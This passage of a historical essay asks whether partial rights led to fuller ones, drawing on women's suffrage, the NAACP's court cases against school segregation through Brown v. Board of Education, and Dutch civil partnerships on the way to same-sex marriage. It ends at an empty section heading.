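Some statistical evidence suggests that women's education and work helped them win the vote. McCammon, Campbell and colleagues, in *How Movements Win* (2001), studied state suffrage movements from 1866 to 1919, when suffragists won significant voting rights in 29 states. They used event history analysis, which estimates how conditions change the chance that a state that has not yet granted these rights will do so in a given year. They found that states were more likely to grant them where "gendered opportunities" were better, meaning that women's roles had changed, such as through entry into colleges and professions,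 in ways that altered men's views of whether women belonged in politics. This supports the claim that education contributed, but women may have entered colleges and professions earlier in states where men were already more willing to let them vote.

Schools were also the first part of government where many American women voted. Kentucky let some widows and single women vote in school elections in 1838. *The Authority of Women in the Political Development of American Public Education* (Pisapia 2010) describes education as the field in which white American women first gained power as voters and officials. Supporters usually justified giving women this power on narrow grounds. Doepke and Tertilt quote an 1894 public letter that asked the mayor of Brooklyn to appoint more women to the school board because of their experience as teachers and mothers. That experience is a good reason to consult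 women about schools, but it has little bearing on whether they should vote on matters such as tariffs or war.

Massachusetts let women vote in school elections from 1879, but few did. In 1895 the state held an advisory referendum on letting women vote in town elections, and allowed women to take part. About 23,000 did, fewer than one in twenty of those who could have registered. Nearly all voted yes, but opponents cited the low turnout as proof that women did not want the vote. Massachusetts men rejected full suffrage by a large majority in 1915. Kentucky's legislature let women in Lexington and two other cities vote in school elections in 1894, but repealed that law in 1902, after more Black women than white women had registered in Lexington.

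Kansas is the best American example of women gaining the vote in steps. Women there could vote in school elections from statehood in 1861, in city elections from 1887 and in all elections from 1912. But male voters rejected full suffrage in 1867 and again in 1894, seven years after women gained the vote in city elections.

### Why legislators granted the vote in parts

In most states, full suffrage required an amendment to the state constitution, which male voters had to approve, but legislators could grant some limited voting rights by ordinary law. Illinois did this in 1913, letting women vote for president and for many local offices, and other states followed. Women's votes now mattered to presidential candidates, so this partial right probably did help produce the Nineteenth Amendment. It helped by giving women political power, as Tocqueville would have expected, and it came only seven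 years before the amendment.

McConnaughy's *The Woman Suffrage Movement in America* (2013) follows suffrage bills through state legislatures and distinguishes two ways a group can get the vote. Under "strategic enfranchisement", a party gives the vote to people it expects to support it. Republicans had this reason to enfranchise Black men after the Civil War. Women seldom got the vote this way, because politicians expected them to divide between the parties much as their husbands did. The alternative, "programmatic enfranchisement", depends on allies who already have votes and make suffrage part of their own demands. A third party can bring this about if neither main party has a majority without it, as McConnaughy finds in Illinois.

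McConnaughy doubts that persuasion on principle could have achieved the same result. In her theoretical chapter, *Bringing Politics Back In*, she points out that suffragists would have had to win over a majority of legislators one by one, and that most state legislators served only a term or two. Suffragists who convinced a legislator that his principles required votes for women would soon have to start again with his successor, while an alliance with his voters would remain after he left. She accepts that ideas can affect which groups look like promising voters or allies, but argues that ideas cannot change policy without an electoral incentive.

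*Winning Woman Suffrage One Step at a Time* (King, Cornwall and Dahlin, 2005) found that argument and organisation mattered more early in the legislative process. Suffragists got legislators to take up the issue, but differences in their tactics and organisation had less effect once a bill came to a vote.

### Fifty years of local votes in Britain

In 1869 Parliament let women who paid local property taxes vote in English town elections. In 1872 a court decided that this applied only to single women and widows, because a wife had no separate legal existence. Even so, about a million women could vote in local elections by 1900. The 1870 law that created local school boards let women vote for them and sit on them.

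Opponents of national suffrage could accept all of this. In her 1889 appeal, Mary Ward welcomed women as voters for school boards and as members of them. She argued that Parliament was different because it dealt with war, foreign policy and the empire, which rested on men's physical strength. The distinction is open to objection, since many male voters were too old to fight, but it helped keep the local vote separate from the national one for almost half a century.

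British women also lost some ground. Parliament abolished the school boards in 1902 and gave their work to county and borough councils. Women could not be elected to those councils until 1907, and in the meantime they could influence schools only as appointed committee members.

Parliament finally acted partly because of a problem with men's votes. Men had to have lived at an address for a year to qualify, and millions of soldiers and war workers had moved. Politicians therefore had to rewrite the rules, and women's war work had made it harder to leave women out. The act of 1918 gave the vote to women over 30 who qualified as local electors, had husbands who did, or were graduates. Parliament thus used the local vote to help decide which women could vote nationally, though it would probably have found another test without it. The local vote's influence is clearer in the form of the 1918 act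 than in its timing.

Teele explains such limits by party interest. Conservative parties that could not stop a reform tried to confine it to women likely to support them. She suggests that governments let women vote in local elections either as a concession, to put off larger demands, or as a trial, to see how women would behave. A successful trial makes the national vote more likely, while a successful concession delays it.

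The last step, from a partial vote to an equal one, took ten years. In 1928 the House of Commons voted by 387 to 10 for the main principle of a bill to let women vote at 21, as men did. Women were already about 40% of the electorate, and few members wanted to tell them that younger women were unfit to vote. Norway took six years, giving the national vote to women with enough income or property in 1907 and to all women in 1913. In both countries a partial national vote led quickly to a full one, which is much better evidence of escalation than the decades that followed the property acts. But both countries were also widening men's rights and becoming more democratic in other ways.

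### Consistency arguments in court

In 1867 Parliament gave the vote to "every man" in the towns who met certain property conditions. Under an earlier law, masculine words in statutes included women unless Parliament had expressly provided otherwise. More than 5,000 women in Manchester who met the property conditions therefore claimed the vote. In *Chorlton v. Lings* (1868), the judges rejected the claim. They held that women had never had the right under the common law, and that Parliament would not have changed this through a general rule about wording.

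American suffragists tried something similar with the Fourteenth Amendment, which protects the "privileges or immunities" of citizens. Winkler (2001) shows that they asked judges to read the Constitution in light of changes in women's legal position, which would have made each earlier reform a reason for the next. In 1872, a St. Louis registrar refused to register Virginia Minor to vote. Her husband had to join her lawsuit against him because Missouri did not let a wife sue alone. In *Minor v. Happersett* (1875), the Supreme Court agreed that she was a citizen but ruled unanimously that citizenship did not include the vote. The justices reasoned that if it did, the country would not have needed the Fifteenth Amendment to protect Black men's votes.

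In *Beresford-Hope v. Lady Sandhurst* (1889), judges interpreted women's right to vote locally as excluding them from seats on London's county council. The case depended on a clause in the law on town elections, which said that masculine words included women in matters connected with the right to vote. Lady Sandhurst's lawyers argued that the clause showed women now belonged to the electorate and could serve like its other members. The judges decided that Parliament had needed the clause only because women were otherwise excluded. Jane Cobden, who was elected to the same council, kept her seat, but a court penalised her for voting as a councillor.

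Women graduates had an even simpler argument. Scottish universities elected their own members of Parliament, and a law of 1868 gave the vote to every "person" on a university's register of graduates who was not under a legal incapacity. The universities began to award degrees to women in the 1890s and put them on the register. Education had thus given these women the qualification in the statute, but in *Nairn v. University of St Andrews* (1909), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, read "person" as "man" and refused them the vote. The Lord Chancellor, Lord Loreburn, would not believe that Parliament had made so large a change "by so furtive a process".

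The Canadian Persons Case ended differently. Canada's constitution of 1867 allowed the government to appoint "qualified persons" to the Senate, and five women from Alberta asked whether this included women. Canada's Supreme Court said no in 1928, relying partly on the English cases. In 1929 the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council in London, which heard appeals from Canada, reversed that decision. Lord Sankey called the exclusion of women from public office "a relic of days more barbarous than ours". He also took another section's reference to "male" voters as a sign that "persons" meant both sexes, the kind of inference that the judges in *Minor* had used to deny women the vote.

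By 1929 most Canadian women had been voting in national elections for over ten years, and a woman had sat in the House of Commons since 1921. Lord Sankey had only to recognise a political change that the earlier judges would have had to start. Politics may not explain the whole difference, because the Canadian law was also worded more favourably, although the law that the graduates relied on in *Nairn* also used the word "person".

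### From the vote to the jury

After American women won the vote, consistency alone was not always enough to get them onto juries, even though many states chose jurors from the list of voters. In Michigan, where women had won the vote in 1918, the state's highest court ruled in 1920 that this made them eligible. Massachusetts also drew jurors from people qualified to vote, under a law with nearly the same wording, but its highest court ruled in 1931 that the legislature had not meant to include women.

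Florida let women serve on juries from 1949, but only if they volunteered. An all-male jury convicted Gwendolyn Hoyt of murdering her husband, and she appealed, arguing that women might have understood her defence better. In *Hoyt v. Florida* (1961), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the rule because a woman was "still regarded as the center of home and family life". Mississippi kept women off state juries altogether until 1968. The Court did not abandon the reasoning of *Hoyt* until *Taylor v. Louisiana* (1975), 55 years after the Nineteenth Amendment.

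*Minor v. Happersett and the Repudiation of Universal Suffrage* (2025) traces the amendment's limited effect to its supporters' arguments. Virginia Minor had claimed the vote as part of equal citizenship, a principle that would also have covered juries. Many later campaigners chose arguments inconsistent with that principle. This may have made the amendment easier to pass, but it left women with a weaker case for anything beyond the vote.

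### The order in other countries

Teele writes that the gradual acceptance of women's legal personhood in the nineteenth century "cleared the legal hurdles" to their enfranchisement. That describes Britain and the United States well, but in several other countries women could vote while wives were still legally subordinate to their husbands.

| | Wives could manage their own property | Women gained the general vote | Years from property to vote |
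|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 1848 | 1917 | 69 |
| England | 1882 | 1918 | 36 |
| New Zealand | 1884 | 1893 | 9 |
| Wyoming | 1869 | 1869 | 0 |
| Switzerland | 1988 | 1971 | −17 |
| France | 1965 | 1944 | −21 |
| Netherlands | 1957 | 1919 | −38 |

A Dutch wife could vote for Parliament in 1922 but could not sign most contracts without her husband's permission until 1957. Until 1965 a French husband could object to his wife taking a job. Wives' property rights were evidently not necessary for the vote. The table does not rule out a role for property, because single women in these countries could own and manage it much earlier, and the argument for women's suffrage could have rested on their rights.

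Switzerland is the hardest case for the idea that property and education lead to the vote. The University of Zurich awarded a doctorate to a woman in 1867, and by the 1880s single women throughout the country could manage their own affairs. In 1887 Emilie Kempin-Spyri, the first Swiss woman with a doctorate in law, argued in the country's highest court that the constitution's promise of equality for all Swiss included women. The judges called her reading new and bold, and rejected it. Swiss men voted against women's suffrage by two to one in 1959, then in favour by about the same margin in 1971.

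Switzerland changes its constitution by referendum, so the question had to go to all of those men. Elsewhere a party that hoped for women's support could pass the reform through a legislature. Teele also blames the cautious tactics of Swiss suffragists. The last canton to hold out was Appenzell Innerrhoden. In 1990 the same court that had rejected Kempin-Spyri's argument ordered it to let women vote in cantonal elections. By then the constitution explicitly guaranteed equal rights for men and women, which voters had approved in 1981.

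### What the statistical studies can tell us

Teele's *Forging the Franchise* (2018), which compares the United States, France and Britain, gives the fullest account of party interest. Teele stresses both competition between parties and the need for a broad women's movement that could help deliver the new votes. Her American chapter, *Remember the Ladies*, finds that states gave women the vote where suffragists had built a large organisation across social divisions and the parties in the legislature were competing closely. Another event history study, *Partisan Competition and Women's Suffrage in the United States*, also links the early western reforms to party competition. It finds that states were more likely to give women the vote if a neighbouring state had already done so, and if they had few women compared with men.

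None of this work isolates the effect of granting women partial rights. Doepke and Tertilt explain why men gave wives economic rights, and Geddes and Lueck examine which states did so. McCammon and colleagues study women's changing roles, while McConnaughy and Teele study parties, legislatures and movements. A researcher could add a variable for whether women in a state could already vote in school elections, but the strength of the state's suffrage movement might explain both that right and full suffrage.

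Arnsbarger (2023), a study of women's employment during the First World War, shows what a better design might look like. It predicts how much women's employment grew in each congressional district by combining each industry's national growth with the district's prewar mix of industries. The predicted growth depends less on local attitudes to women than the actual growth does, so it gives a cleaner estimate of how war work affected support for suffrage. A similar study of partial votes would need a case where women in some states got the school or city vote and women in others did not, for reasons unrelated to the strength of their states' suffrage movements.

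Court rulings come closest to testing whether partial rights lead to fuller ones. Michigan's legislature gave women the vote in city elections in 1893, but the state's highest court struck the law down that year, ruling that the legislature had no power to create a new class of voters. A similar law in Kansas survived. Kansas women won the full vote in 1912, six years before Michigan women did in 1918. We would expect that order if the city vote helped lead to full suffrage, but Michigan men came within about 800 votes of approving full suffrage in 1912, even though women there didn't have the city vote.

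## Did partial victories in court bring down racial segregation?

Courts rejected most of the consistency arguments that suffragists made. Lawyers for Black Americans had more success challenging segregated schools. Between 1936 and 1954 they won a series of cases, each relying partly on the one before. In the last, the Supreme Court declared segregation in public schools unconstitutional. Historians disagree about whether the early rulings made the last one hard to avoid, and about how much any of them changed life in the South.

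### Civil, political and social equality

Defenders of segregation relied on a distinction that Republicans in Congress had drawn just after the Civil War. The historian Eric Foner explains in PBS's *Civil Rights During Reconstruction* that Americans at the time recognised several degrees of equality. Civil equality was equality before the law, and political equality was the right to vote. Social equality was a vaguer idea about the races mixing in daily life, and opponents of Reconstruction used it to frighten white people.

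The Civil Rights Act of 1866 dealt only with civil equality. It gave citizens of every race the same right as white citizens to make contracts, sue, testify and own property. James Wilson of Iowa, who managed the bill in the House of Representatives, assured members that it would not give Black men the vote, put them on juries or send their children to school with white children.

The distinction between civil and political rights lasted only four years. Dickinson College's *What was the most significant constitutional change of the Reconstruction era?* traces the Fifteenth Amendment of 1870 to an 1867 act of Congress that made the defeated Southern states let Black men vote.

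Republicans had practical reasons to move so fast. Under the Constitution, only three fifths of enslaved people had counted toward a state's seats in the House, so after abolition the South would return with more seats. Republicans could hope to win them only if Black men voted. Southern legislatures had also passed harsh laws restricting Black people's work and movement, which convinced many Republicans that civil rights would not last unless Black men could vote to defend them. A desire for consistency also played some part, since Democrats called it hypocrisy that Congress required Black suffrage in the South after 1867 while many Northern states still refused it.

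The Republicans' speeches may have led them to support further rights. Kirt Wilson, in *The Reconstruction Desegregation Debate*, argues that they justified each measure in broad language about equality, and that this changed what members of Congress expected of one another. In 1875 Congress banned racial discrimination in inns, theatres and public transport, though it dropped a clause on schools. The principle behind an earlier right could also be a reason to reject a new one. W. W. Norton's *The Making of Radical Reconstruction* says Congress rejected a plan to give former slaves land from Southern estates because most members thought property rights too sacred.

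The Supreme Court struck down the 1875 act by eight to one in the *Civil Rights Cases* (1883). Justice Joseph Bradley held that the Fourteenth Amendment restrains states, not private businesses such as inns. He added that Congress in 1866 had not tried to adjust "the social rights of men and races in the community". Justice Harlan, the grandfather of the justice in *Katzenbach v. Morgan*, dissented alone. He agreed that the law should not govern social rights, but thought using a railway was no more a social right than walking down a public street.

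In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), the Court considered a Louisiana law that required railways to provide "equal, but separate" carriages. The state itself was discriminating, so Bradley's main reason did not apply. The Court still upheld the law, seven to one, reasoning that the Fourteenth Amendment was not meant to enforce "social, as distinguished from political equality". It also argued from precedent, since judges had long accepted separate schools, even in Massachusetts. Later courts cited *Plessy* to defend separate schools, which shows that arguments from consistency could extend segregation as well as rights.

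### Why "separate but equal" was vulnerable

Homer Plessy's lawyers argued that separation marked Black people as inferior. The Court replied, in a passage that *Ackerman's Brown* quotes, that Black people felt insulted only because they chose "to put that construction upon it". A judge who agreed could dismiss any complaint about what segregation meant. A complaint about money was much harder to dismiss, because the lawyer was asking only for the equality that *Plessy* already required. In 1949–50, for example, Clarendon County in South Carolina spent $179 on each white pupil and $43 on each Black pupil.

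In the early 1930s, the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), founded in 1909, began to plan a campaign around this weakness. According to *The NAACP and School Inequality*, the NAACP won a grant for the work but never received most of the money because of the Depression. It did get a report from the lawyer Nathan Margold, who warned that suing for equal facilities one district at a time would take forever. He proposed attacking segregation itself wherever states used it to keep Black schools inferior.

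Charles Hamilton Houston, who had run Howard University's law school, took charge of the campaign in 1935 and chose more modest targets. He sued for equal pay for Black teachers and for places for Black students in graduate and professional schools. Most Southern states had no law or medical school for Black students, so he didn't have to prove that a separate school was worse than the white one. Building a good school for a few students would be very expensive. Judges also knew from their own education what a good law school was like.

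### From one law school to every public school

Donald Murray, a graduate of Amherst College, applied to the University of Maryland's law school, which refused him because he was Black. Maryland had no other public law school, but it had just created $200 scholarships for Black students to study elsewhere. In *Pearson v. Murray* (1936), the state's highest court found the scholarships inadequate. The fund could pay for about 50 of them, and 113 people had applied twelve days before applications closed. Even a student who received one would have to travel to another state or live there.

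The judges accepted that Maryland could segregate students by race, but insisted that whatever system it chose "must furnish equality of treatment now". Each facility had to be equal, so the state could not make up for a whites-only law school by spending as much on a technical school for Black students. Because the state had only one law school, that school had to admit Murray.

The same lawyers soon learned how narrow this victory was when they asked the same court, in *Williams v. Zimmerman* (1937), to admit Margaret Williams to a white high school in Baltimore County. The county had no high school for Black children, but it paid for them to attend one in the city if they passed an examination. Margaret had scored 244, and the pass mark was 250. The judges ruled against her. They called separation "normal treatment in this state" and said that allowing it meant allowing some incidental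 inequalities. If the examination was unfair, they said, she could ask for a better one or for a place at the city school. *Murray* did not help her, because she had a separate school to go to.

The NAACP took the law school argument to the U.S. Supreme Court in *Missouri ex rel. Gaines v. Canada* (1938). Lloyd Gaines wanted to study law at the University of Missouri, but the state offered instead to pay his fees in a neighbouring state until Lincoln University, its university for Black students, opened a law school. The Maryland judges had left open whether paying for study elsewhere could ever be enough, and the Supreme Court ruled six to two that it could not. The Court said that the validity of a law separating the races "rests wholly upon the equality of the privileges" that the state itself provides. It also said that Gaines's right was personal, so it didn't matter how few other Black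 students wanted to study law.

Justice James McReynolds warned in dissent that Missouri might respond by closing its law school. Instead, the state opened a separate one for Black students at Lincoln University in 1939. Gaines had disappeared in Chicago that March, so no court ever compared the two schools. Nobody has established what happened to him.

The Court had said that Gaines was entitled to enter the university "in the absence of other and proper provision" within the state. In *Sipuel v Board of Regents of UOK Brief for Petitioner* (1947), Thurgood Marshall, Houston's former student and later a Supreme Court justice, and his colleagues described how other judges had used this language to make the ruling almost worthless. When Lucile Bluford applied to Missouri's school of journalism, a federal judge told her that she could not complain until she had asked Lincoln to create a journalism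 school and been refused, though white applicants did not have to make such a request. Missouri's supreme court added that Lincoln could have a reasonable time to build the school.

Marshall asked the Supreme Court to have his client, Ada Lois Sipuel, admitted at once to Oklahoma's only public law school, and to reconsider "separate but equal". In *Sipuel v. Board of Regents* (1948), the Court ruled four days after the hearing ended. Citing *Gaines*, it said Oklahoma must give her a legal education "as soon as it does for applicants of any other group". It did not mention separate schools, but *Gaines* had approved of them, and the Oklahoma Supreme Court (1948) quoted that approval. Within about two weeks, the state had improvised a law school in its capitol building. Sipuel refused to attend, and the U.S. Supreme Court declined to intervene.

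Texas made more of an effort when Heman Sweatt applied to its law school. A state judge gave officials six months to provide an alternative, and by the time the case reached Washington they had opened a permanent one. *Sweatt v. Painter* (1950) sets out the comparison:

| | University of Texas | School for Black students |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time professors | 16 | 5 |
| Students | 850 | 23 |
| Library volumes | 65,000 | 16,500 |

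The Court could have stopped there, but it added that the University of Texas was also superior in qualities "incapable of objective measurement", such as its reputation, its traditions and the influence of its alumni. The new school also cut Sweatt off from 85% of Texans, including most of the lawyers, judges and jurors he would deal with. If a good law school needs a long history and powerful alumni, no state can build an equal one in a few years, however much it spends. The Court told the university to admit Sweatt, but said it did not need to reconsider *Plessy*.

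On the same day, the Supreme Court decided *McLaurin v. Oklahoma State Regents for Higher Education* (1950). George McLaurin, who was studying for a doctorate in education, had the same teachers, classes and library as white students. But the university made him sit in a row for Black students, and at separate tables in the library and cafeteria. The Court unanimously struck down these rules because they limited his ability to study and "exchange views with other students". Since his books and buildings were the same as white students', the inequality had to lie in the separation itself. By October, *Graduate Schools Admit Negroes* (1950) was reporting that Southern graduate and professional schools were opening to Black students.

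In *Brown v. Board of Education of Topeka* (1954), the NAACP asked the Supreme Court to end segregation in public schools even where the buildings and teachers were equal. Lower courts had found that officials had equalised the Black and white schools in these cases or were doing so. The justices turned to intangible considerations, as they had in *Sweatt* and *McLaurin*, and said these applied "with added force to children in grade and high schools". They found that segregation gave Black children a sense of inferiority that harmed their learning, and concluded that separate schools were "inherently unequal".

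By then, Southern states had begun to respond to demands for equal facilities by providing them. South Carolina had introduced a sales tax in 1951 to pay for better schools, many of them for Black children, in the hope of keeping segregation. *School Desegregation in Mississippi* (Loewen, 1973) describes "equalization" as that state's immediate reaction to *Brown*. If the South had spent this money twenty years earlier, the NAACP might have won better facilities under a form of segregation that was harder to challenge.

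### How much was planned, and how much followed

Schlager Group's *Charles Hamilton Houston's "Educational Inequalities Must Go!"* calls the campaign a "long-range, carefully orchestrated legal strategy". Mark Tushnet's history, *The NAACP's Legal Strategy against Segregated Education* (1987), describes a less orderly campaign. Houston did not follow Margold's main proposal. The NAACP had few lawyers and little money, and it depended on volunteers such as Murray and Sweatt who would put up with years of delay. It spent much of its time on suits for equal teacher pay, partly because teachers were valuable supporters. The lawyers did not decide until 1950 to stop asking for equal schools and attack segregation in every new case. Some Black communities would have preferred better schools, even if they remained segregated.

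Tushnet does not deny that the lawyers planned. They chose McLaurin from eight possible plaintiffs, and Marshall later explained that they wanted a man in his sixties because opponents kept warning of intermarriage. But a sequence of cases chosen as the lawyers went along is different evidence from what a sequence designed by Houston in 1935 would be. After they won in 1954, it was easy to pick out the cases that led to that victory and forget *Williams v. Zimmerman*.

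The earlier rulings did not force the justices to decide *Brown* as they did. In *From Jim Crow to Civil Rights* (2004), the legal historian Michael Klarman uses the justices' notes to reconstruct their private discussion of December 1952. He counts four justices who were clearly ready to end school segregation, two who probably wanted to keep it and three who were undecided. Chief Justice Fred Vinson was one of the two who probably wanted to keep it, even though he had written the opinions in *Sweatt* and *McLaurin*, so he evidently saw a difference between a graduate school and a primary school. Vinson died in September 1953, and his successor, Earl Warren, persuaded the others to rule unanimously against school segregation.

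Precedent still made the decision easier. In 1935 the justices would have had to reject *Plessy* outright, but by 1954 they could present *Brown* as an application of their rulings on law schools. The public had also already seen Black students enter Southern universities without disaster. This fits Volokh's point about small changes.

The Court abandoned one of the principles behind the NAACP's earlier victories when it chose a remedy in *Brown*. Murray had won because the state owed him equality "now", and in *Sweatt* the Court had called the right "personal and present". But in its second *Brown* ruling, in 1955, the Court told school boards to desegregate "with all deliberate speed", which let them delay even though most of the children in the original cases had little time to wait.

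### Ten years with little change

The political scientist Gerald Rosenberg argued in *The Hollow Hope* (1991) that *Brown* by itself achieved almost nothing in the South. He collected figures on the share of Black children in the eleven former Confederate states who attended school with any white children.

| School year | Black children in school with white children |
|---|---|
| 1954–55 | 0.001% |
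| 1959–60 | 0.16% |
| 1962–63 | 0.45% |
| 1963–64 | 1.2% |
| 1964–65 | 2.3% |
| 1966–67 | 16.9% |
| 1968–69 | 32.0% |
| 1970–71 | 85.9% |
| 1972–73 | 91.3% |

In 1963 the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, a federal fact-finding agency, asked Congress to require every school board that still assigned pupils by race to publish a plan to desegregate. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 let the federal government sue school boards and withhold money from them, and a 1965 act greatly increased the money they stood to lose. Anniston, Alabama, kept separate school systems until the mid-1960s. Southern Changes' *Profiles in Change* reports that the city began to desegregate its schools because federal officials enforced the 1964 act.

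Rosenberg's figures are strong evidence against the idea that officials obey a new principle once a court has announced it, but weaker evidence that *Brown* had no effect. In the border states, such as Missouri and Maryland, about 40% of Black children were in school with white children by 1956–57, eight years before the Civil Rights Act. Many officials there complied because resistance was weaker. The largest rise in the table, from 32% to 86%, came just after the Supreme Court required plans that would work immediately (1968) and ordered 30 Mississippi districts to desegregate at once (1969). Rosenberg's theory allows for this, since he thinks courts can succeed when other branches of government support them.

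The later figures also overstate how mixed the schools were. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *The Status of School Desegregation in the South 1970* (1970), a joint report by six organisations, drew on monitors' visits to more than 400 districts. It found that many Black and white children in officially desegregated systems still went to separate schools.

### Prince Edward County

One of the cases decided in *Brown* came from Prince Edward County in rural Virginia. In 1951 Barbara Johns, aged 16, led a strike at the county's overcrowded Black high school, where some classes met in tar-paper shacks. The students wanted a better building, but the NAACP's lawyers said they would sue only to end segregation. The students and their parents agreed.

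They won in 1954, but the county did nothing for five years. When a court ordered it to start desegregating in 1959, its governing board stopped collecting taxes for schools and closed every public school. White families set up private schools, which for a time received public money through tuition grants and tax credits, so the closures were levelling down only in appearance. Black families turned down an offer of separate private schools because they wanted to continue the case. About 1,700 Black children lost their public schools. Some left to live with relatives or strangers elsewhere, while others had no formal schooling until a privately funded school system opened in 1963.

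In *Griffin v. County School Board* (1964), the Supreme Court held that Prince Edward County, Virginia, could not close its public schools to avoid desegregation while the state kept them open elsewhere. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the time for "mere 'deliberate speed' has run out", and the Court said a judge could order the county to levy taxes to fund the schools. They reopened that September, when students who had been 13 at the time of the 1959 closure were 18.

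The Court was less strict with a city that actually withdrew a benefit from everyone. Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools rather than integrate them, and the justices allowed this by five votes to four in *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971).

### The backlash

Klarman thinks *Brown* helped end segregation mainly by provoking its defenders. He argues that race relations in the South were slowly improving before 1954. The share of Black Southerners registered to vote had risen from about 3% in 1940 to 20% in 1952. In Alabama, Jim Folsom, a relative moderate on race, won the Democratic nomination for governor shortly before *Brown*. Four years later, the leading candidates competed to sound the most committed to segregation. George Wallace lost the nomination that year, then took a harder line and won the next one.

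Politicians who had promised all-out resistance to desegregation had reason to use force against demonstrators. In Birmingham in 1963, the police commissioner, Eugene "Bull" Connor, turned dogs and fire hoses on protesters in front of television cameras. Klarman cites polls in which the share of Americans who considered civil rights the country's most urgent problem rose from 4% before the Birmingham protests to 52% afterwards. President Kennedy proposed a civil rights bill that June. Violence at Selma, Alabama, in 1965 led to the Voting Rights Act in the same way.

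On this account, *Brown* caused escalation, but its reasoning didn't have to persuade anyone in Alabama or Congress. This explains the ten years of delay and the sudden change that followed, which a theory based on precedent does not. The account is less convincing about what would have happened without *Brown*. Any serious challenge to segregation might have provoked the same politicians, and there had to be demonstrators for Connor to attack. A backlash can also outlast the sympathy it creates. The Equal Justice Initiative, a legal charity, points out that voters went on electing segregationists to high office long after 1965.

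### What the rulings gave the movement

Those who give litigation more credit say Rosenberg looks for its effects in the wrong place. The political scientist Michael McCann argues that lawsuits can help a movement even when officials ignore the rulings, because they give people a language for their grievances and a reason to think they can win. The historian David Garrow points to Montgomery, Alabama, where Jo Ann Robinson, a college teacher, warned the mayor of a possible bus boycott four days after *Brown*. When the boycott began in December 1955, Martin Luther King told the first mass meeting, "If we are wrong, the Supreme Court of this nation is wrong."

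Robinson's letter did not mention *Brown*, and Black residents of Baton Rouge, Louisiana, had boycotted their buses in 1953, before the ruling. Rosenberg also found little lasting increase in press coverage of civil rights in the years just after the ruling. So a boycott could start without *Brown*, but the ruling may have changed what the protesters asked for. Montgomery's leaders at first wanted only a fairer division of seats between Black and white passengers. Two months later their lawyers relied on *Brown* to challenge segregation on the buses altogether, and the boycott ended in December 1956 after the Supreme Court ruled for them. The Court also extended *Brown* to beaches and golf courses in brief orders, without explaining why a ruling about children's education applied there.

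The Freedom Rides of 1961 are better evidence that a ruling could help protesters. The Supreme Court had held in 1960 that restaurants in bus stations serving interstate passengers could not segregate them. Southern stations ignored the ruling, so Black and white volunteers rode south together to test it. Mobs beat them and burned one of their buses. That autumn federal regulators ordered the bus companies and stations to comply. The ruling had little effect until people risked their lives, but it let them demand that the government enforce existing law rather than pass a new one.

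Social equality was the last area to gain legal protection. In 1964 Congress banned discrimination in hotels and theatres, as it had in 1875. Because the *Civil Rights Cases* (1883) still stood, Congress relied mainly on its power to regulate trade between states. The Court upheld the ban on that basis without overruling the 1883 decision. In *The Lost Promise of Reconstruction*, Foner argues that such precedents still limit civil rights law. In the two years after *Brown*, the justices avoided a challenge to Virginia's ban on interracial marriage, fearing that taking the case would increase resistance to school desegregation. They struck the ban down in *Loving v. Virginia* in 1967, when 34 states had no such law.

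## Did civil partnerships speed or stall same-sex marriage?

Legislators usually offered same-sex couples something less than marriage first, whereas interracial couples could marry at once when the US Supreme Court struck down the last bans on their marriages in 1967. In 1989 Denmark became the first country to let same-sex couples register a partnership, which gave them most of the rights of marriage under another name. Other countries and some American states followed, often calling the new status a civil partnership or civil union. Some campaigners welcomed it as a step towards marriage, while others feared it would satisfy enough people to take marriage off the agenda.

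### The Dutch sequence

On 1 April 2001 the Netherlands became the first country to open marriage to same-sex couples. Waaldijk, who had sat on the government commission that recommended the change, presents it in *Small Change* (2001) as the end of a long series of modest reforms.

| Year | Dutch reform |
|---|---|
| 1811 | Homosexual acts stop being a crime |
| 1971 | The age of consent becomes the same for everyone |
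| From 1979 | Couples who live together unmarried gain rights in one field after another, including rent, tax and immigration |
| 1992 and 1994 | New laws explicitly ban discrimination against gay people |
| 1998 | Same-sex couples can register a partnership and share custody of a child |
| 2001 | Same-sex couples can marry, and can jointly adopt Dutch children |

He draws two "laws" from this and other European histories. One, the law of standard sequences, is that legislatures usually decriminalise homosexuality, then ban discrimination, then recognise couples and parents, and that each step encourages the next. The argument is that a legislature looks inconsistent if it has declared it wrong to treat gay people differently but its own family law still does so.

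According to the "law of small change", a reform will pass only if it looks small or if legislators attach a minor provision that signals continued disapproval. The Dutch partnership law had several such provisions. A woman whose registered partner gave birth did not become the child's second parent, foreigners without a right of residence could not register, and pension funds could pay a surviving partner less than they would pay a widow.

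In February 1998 the Dutch government tried to stop at registered partnership. It rejected the commission's five-to-three recommendation to open marriage to same-sex couples, arguing that they now had virtually equal rights and that other countries would not recognise their marriages. But that April the lower house of parliament voted 81 to 56 for opening marriage to them. In a survey, 80% of same-sex couples who had registered said they would have married if they could. Waaldijk points out that the partnership law had left couples few legal reasons to want marriage and the government few reasons to refuse it.

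He also mentions a change of government in 1994, when the Christian Democrats went into opposition for the first time in about eighty years. All but two of their members in the lower house voted against the marriage bill in 2000. The same argument might have taken much longer to succeed if they had stayed in government. The order of events in the Netherlands doesn't quite fit the theory either, since couples began to gain rights more than a decade before the anti-discrimination laws.

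Waaldijk (1994), in *Standard Sequences in the Legal Recognition of Homosexuality*, had already found exceptions elsewhere. Ireland banned incitement to hatred against gay people in 1989, four years before it decriminalised sex between men. Britain went backwards in 1988 by forbidding local councils to promote homosexuality. He responded by dividing the law into eleven fields, each with its own sequence, which describes the history better but also makes the theory easier to fit to any outcome.

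His later survey covered 23 jurisdictions in 21 European countries from 1965 to 2016. It found nine typical sequences:

- Public attitudes improve before rights arrive.
- Legal recognition comes before social legitimacy.
- Practical rights come before formal status.
- Partnership comes before marriage.
- Rights for bad times, such as illness and death, come before rights for good times, such as sharing a surname.
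- Responsibilities come before benefits.
- Rights for one partner come before rights for the couple.
- Immigration rights are among the first.
- Parenting rights are among the last.

The first two are hard to refute, because one of them fits a country whether its public or its parliament moved first. The others are more informative. The rule that most countries had extended to same-sex couples cost the couples money, because it reduced a person's welfare benefits based on a partner's income. The survey also found that couples already had most of the practical rights when countries opened marriage to them, so this last step mainly changed their status.

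### Critics and failed forecasts

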